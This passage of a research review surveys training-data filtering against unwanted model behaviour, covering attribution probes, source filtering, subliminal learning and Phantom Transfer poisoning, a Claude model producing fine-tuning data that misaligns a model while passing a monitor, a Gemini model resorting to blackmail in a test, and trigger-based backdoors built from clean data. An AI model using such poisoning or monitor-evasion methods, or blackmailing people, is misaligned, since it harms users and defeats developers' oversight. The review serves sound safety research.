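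| How they chose what to delete | Share of the risky advice deleted | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0% | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Internal signals before and after fine-tuning | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| A language model's judgement | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| Source label | 100% | 0.00% |

Filtering by source worked perfectly here because all the harmful examples, and only those, had the same label. Content filtering worked just as well, even though the language model missed 163 of the risky examples, which suggests that the few left in the data were not enough to change the trained model's general behaviour.

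The amount of risky advice deleted does not fully explain how much misalignment remained. EK-FAC caught slightly more of the advice than the comparison of internal signals did, but left about twice as much misalignment. Apparently, some pieces of bad advice were more harmful than others, and EK-FAC was worse at finding the more harmful ones.

The two experiments differ in how many of the examples cause the behaviour. In the controlled test, only half the examples caused the harm, so a good ranking could separate them from the rest. With the ordinary behaviours of an assistant, almost any example may push the model towards the same role, which would leave no distinct group for a source label to identify. The controlled test also measured a behaviour that the ordinary conversations gave the model no reason to adopt.

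### A case where attribution worked

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reports more success with a problem that nobody had deliberately introduced (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, 2026). The problem arose in OLMo 2 during a stage of training that uses pairs of responses with one marked as better. Before this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

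Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's internal signals differed between complying and refusing, then used this difference as a probe to find training pairs whose preferred and rejected responses differed in a similar way. They deleted the 30,000 closest matches out of 378,000 pairs and repeated the training. Harmful responses fell by 63%, with no loss on tests of mathematics, following instructions or answering harmless requests. Once they had the probe, the search cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that read every pair. Those two methods reduced harmful responses less than the probe did when 30,000 pairs were deleted, but more at the smallest number tested.

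Many of the top matches were pairs in which a person or a model had marked compliance with a harmful request as the better response. Swapping the two labels instead of deleting the pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%, consistent with what Luo, Wang and colleagues found when they rewrote examples.

The largest reduction came from filtering by source. Twenty language models had generated the responses in the data, and dropping everything from the four worst reduced harmful responses by 84%. This may have removed more data than the other cuts did, and Xiao and Aranguri needed the probe to identify those four models. Still, knowing which model wrote a response was evidently useful for filtering out this behaviour.

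Like the MATS team's exception, this case involved refusing harmful requests, so it may be better evidence of how easily filters can change refusal than of how they affect behaviour in general.

### The model that wrote the data as a source

Engels and Nanda found that which model writes synthetic data can matter more than what the data is about. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no later training. It had three odd traits that other models lacked: it expressed negative emotions, got confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced the confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher, the model that had written the responses used for fine-tuning.

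For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with ones from a different teacher removed both traits, but deleting the prompts altogether did not. As with swapped labels, the new teacher's responses may have taught something else. Negative emotion depended less on which teacher wrote the responses. Engels and Nanda still do not know which features of the data transmitted the traits despite their filters.

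Source filtering has an advantage for unwanted behaviour that it lacks for facts. If a trait comes from a particular model, a developer can drop everything that model wrote without recognising the trait in any of it. This requires a record of which model wrote each text, which developers may have for their own synthetic data but not for web pages. Replacing the dropped text with another model's answers may also work better than only removing it.

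### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The clearest reason to consider who or what wrote the training text is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered. A model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists can acquire the preference. A content filter can't detect the trait in the lists because the numbers don't refer to owls. The two models have to start from the same weights, so the danger is mostly limited to developers who train new models on output from closely related ones.

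*Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a form of this that is harder to avoid. The researchers collected short answers from a model with a positive attitude towards a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns, including words like "Parliament" and "sterling". A language model that had been told about the attack then checked each remaining answer three times, and they deleted any in which it detected even slight favour towards the target. The answers that were left appeared to teach only brevity, but models trained on them still picked up the attitude. A later post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, reports that the effect occurs across different model families and that even strong defences made little difference.

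According to the same post, the strength of the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike the attack in which 250 documents were enough at every model size. If that is right, a filter that deletes mostly harmless examples could strengthen the effect, because the poisoned examples it misses would make up a larger share of the remaining data.

Researchers disagree about how the attitude gets through. The answers may contain faint traces of meaning that an expert on the subject could detect, or they may bring out a character in the model that happens to hold the attitude. A better content filter could help with the traces, but it would help little if the data brought out a character through features that mean nothing to a reader.

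Attribution sometimes helps, but it is unreliable. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that its success varied with the combination of model and bias. Deleting single tokens worked much better than deleting whole examples, as Rathi and Radford found for medical knowledge. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda write in *GhostBusters* that simple methods, such as a language model's judgement, can work well when the documents plainly display a behaviour, but that the task becomes much harder when the signal is faint and spread across the data. They identified the trait hidden in the data from *Phantom Transfer*. A developer who knows that a dataset carries a trait can discard all of it without knowing which examples are responsible.

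### Harmful data that passes a monitor

Unwanted behaviour can get past a filter in ordinary prose as well as through subliminal learning. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They asked a Claude model for fine-tuning examples that would misalign a small research model but still get past a monitor. This monitor resembled the ones that Anthropic runs on its own training data. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

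The result shows that a passage can look harmless to a capable reader and still teach harmful behaviour. It does not show how often such data occurs naturally, because the contest favoured the attacker by letting Claude practise against the monitor without limit. The monitor is also only one of several defences at Anthropic, and nobody deployed the resulting models. Fiction is especially hard to filter, because a filter strict enough to remove every story with a villain would remove much of literature.

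### Harmless data that makes other data harmful

All of these filters evaluate examples or sources one at a time. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can fail even when each evaluation is correct. In their experiments, training a model on a set of poisoned examples alone had little or no effect, but adding clean examples of the same kind to the set created a hidden behaviour.

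In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks under an instruction that asked only for a passing score. Researchers sometimes add such instructions hoping that the model will link the cheating to the instruction and behave well without it. When trained only on these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time with the instruction present, about as often as before training. When the training data also included honest answers given under a normal instruction, the figure rose to 15.7%. The model behaved as well as before under the normal instruction, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the change.

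The effect was much larger for a harmless trait, answering in German. A model trained on 5,000 number lists from a teacher model instructed to speak German never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists from the same teacher without that instruction, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time, but only if the prompt contained a name that had accompanied the original 5,000 lists. More training on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

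Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose the model gives weight *a* to the kind of task and weight *b* to the trigger, which is the name or instruction that accompanies the poisoned examples. If the task is the stronger signal by three to one, fitting the poisoned examples requires

3*a* + *b* = 1.

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Training tends to favour small weights, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. These weights link the trait mostly to the task, so the trigger has little effect on an unrelated question. Clean examples have the same task without the trigger or the trait, so adding them requires 3*a* = 0. Then *a* must be 0 and *b* must be 1, so the trigger alone produces the trait.

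A developer might test a source by training a small model on it alone and checking how the model behaves. The cheating examples would have passed that test. The honest answers would have passed both the test and any filter, because nothing was wrong with them. The problem would appear only in a model trained on both sources and tested with the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues demonstrated this in small models with datasets they built for the purpose. The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones closely, and unrelated conversations alone did not produce the effect. It is unknown whether similar combinations arise by chance in a pretraining corpus, where thousands of sources overlap in subject and format. If they do, the effect of dropping one source will depend on which others the developer keeps.
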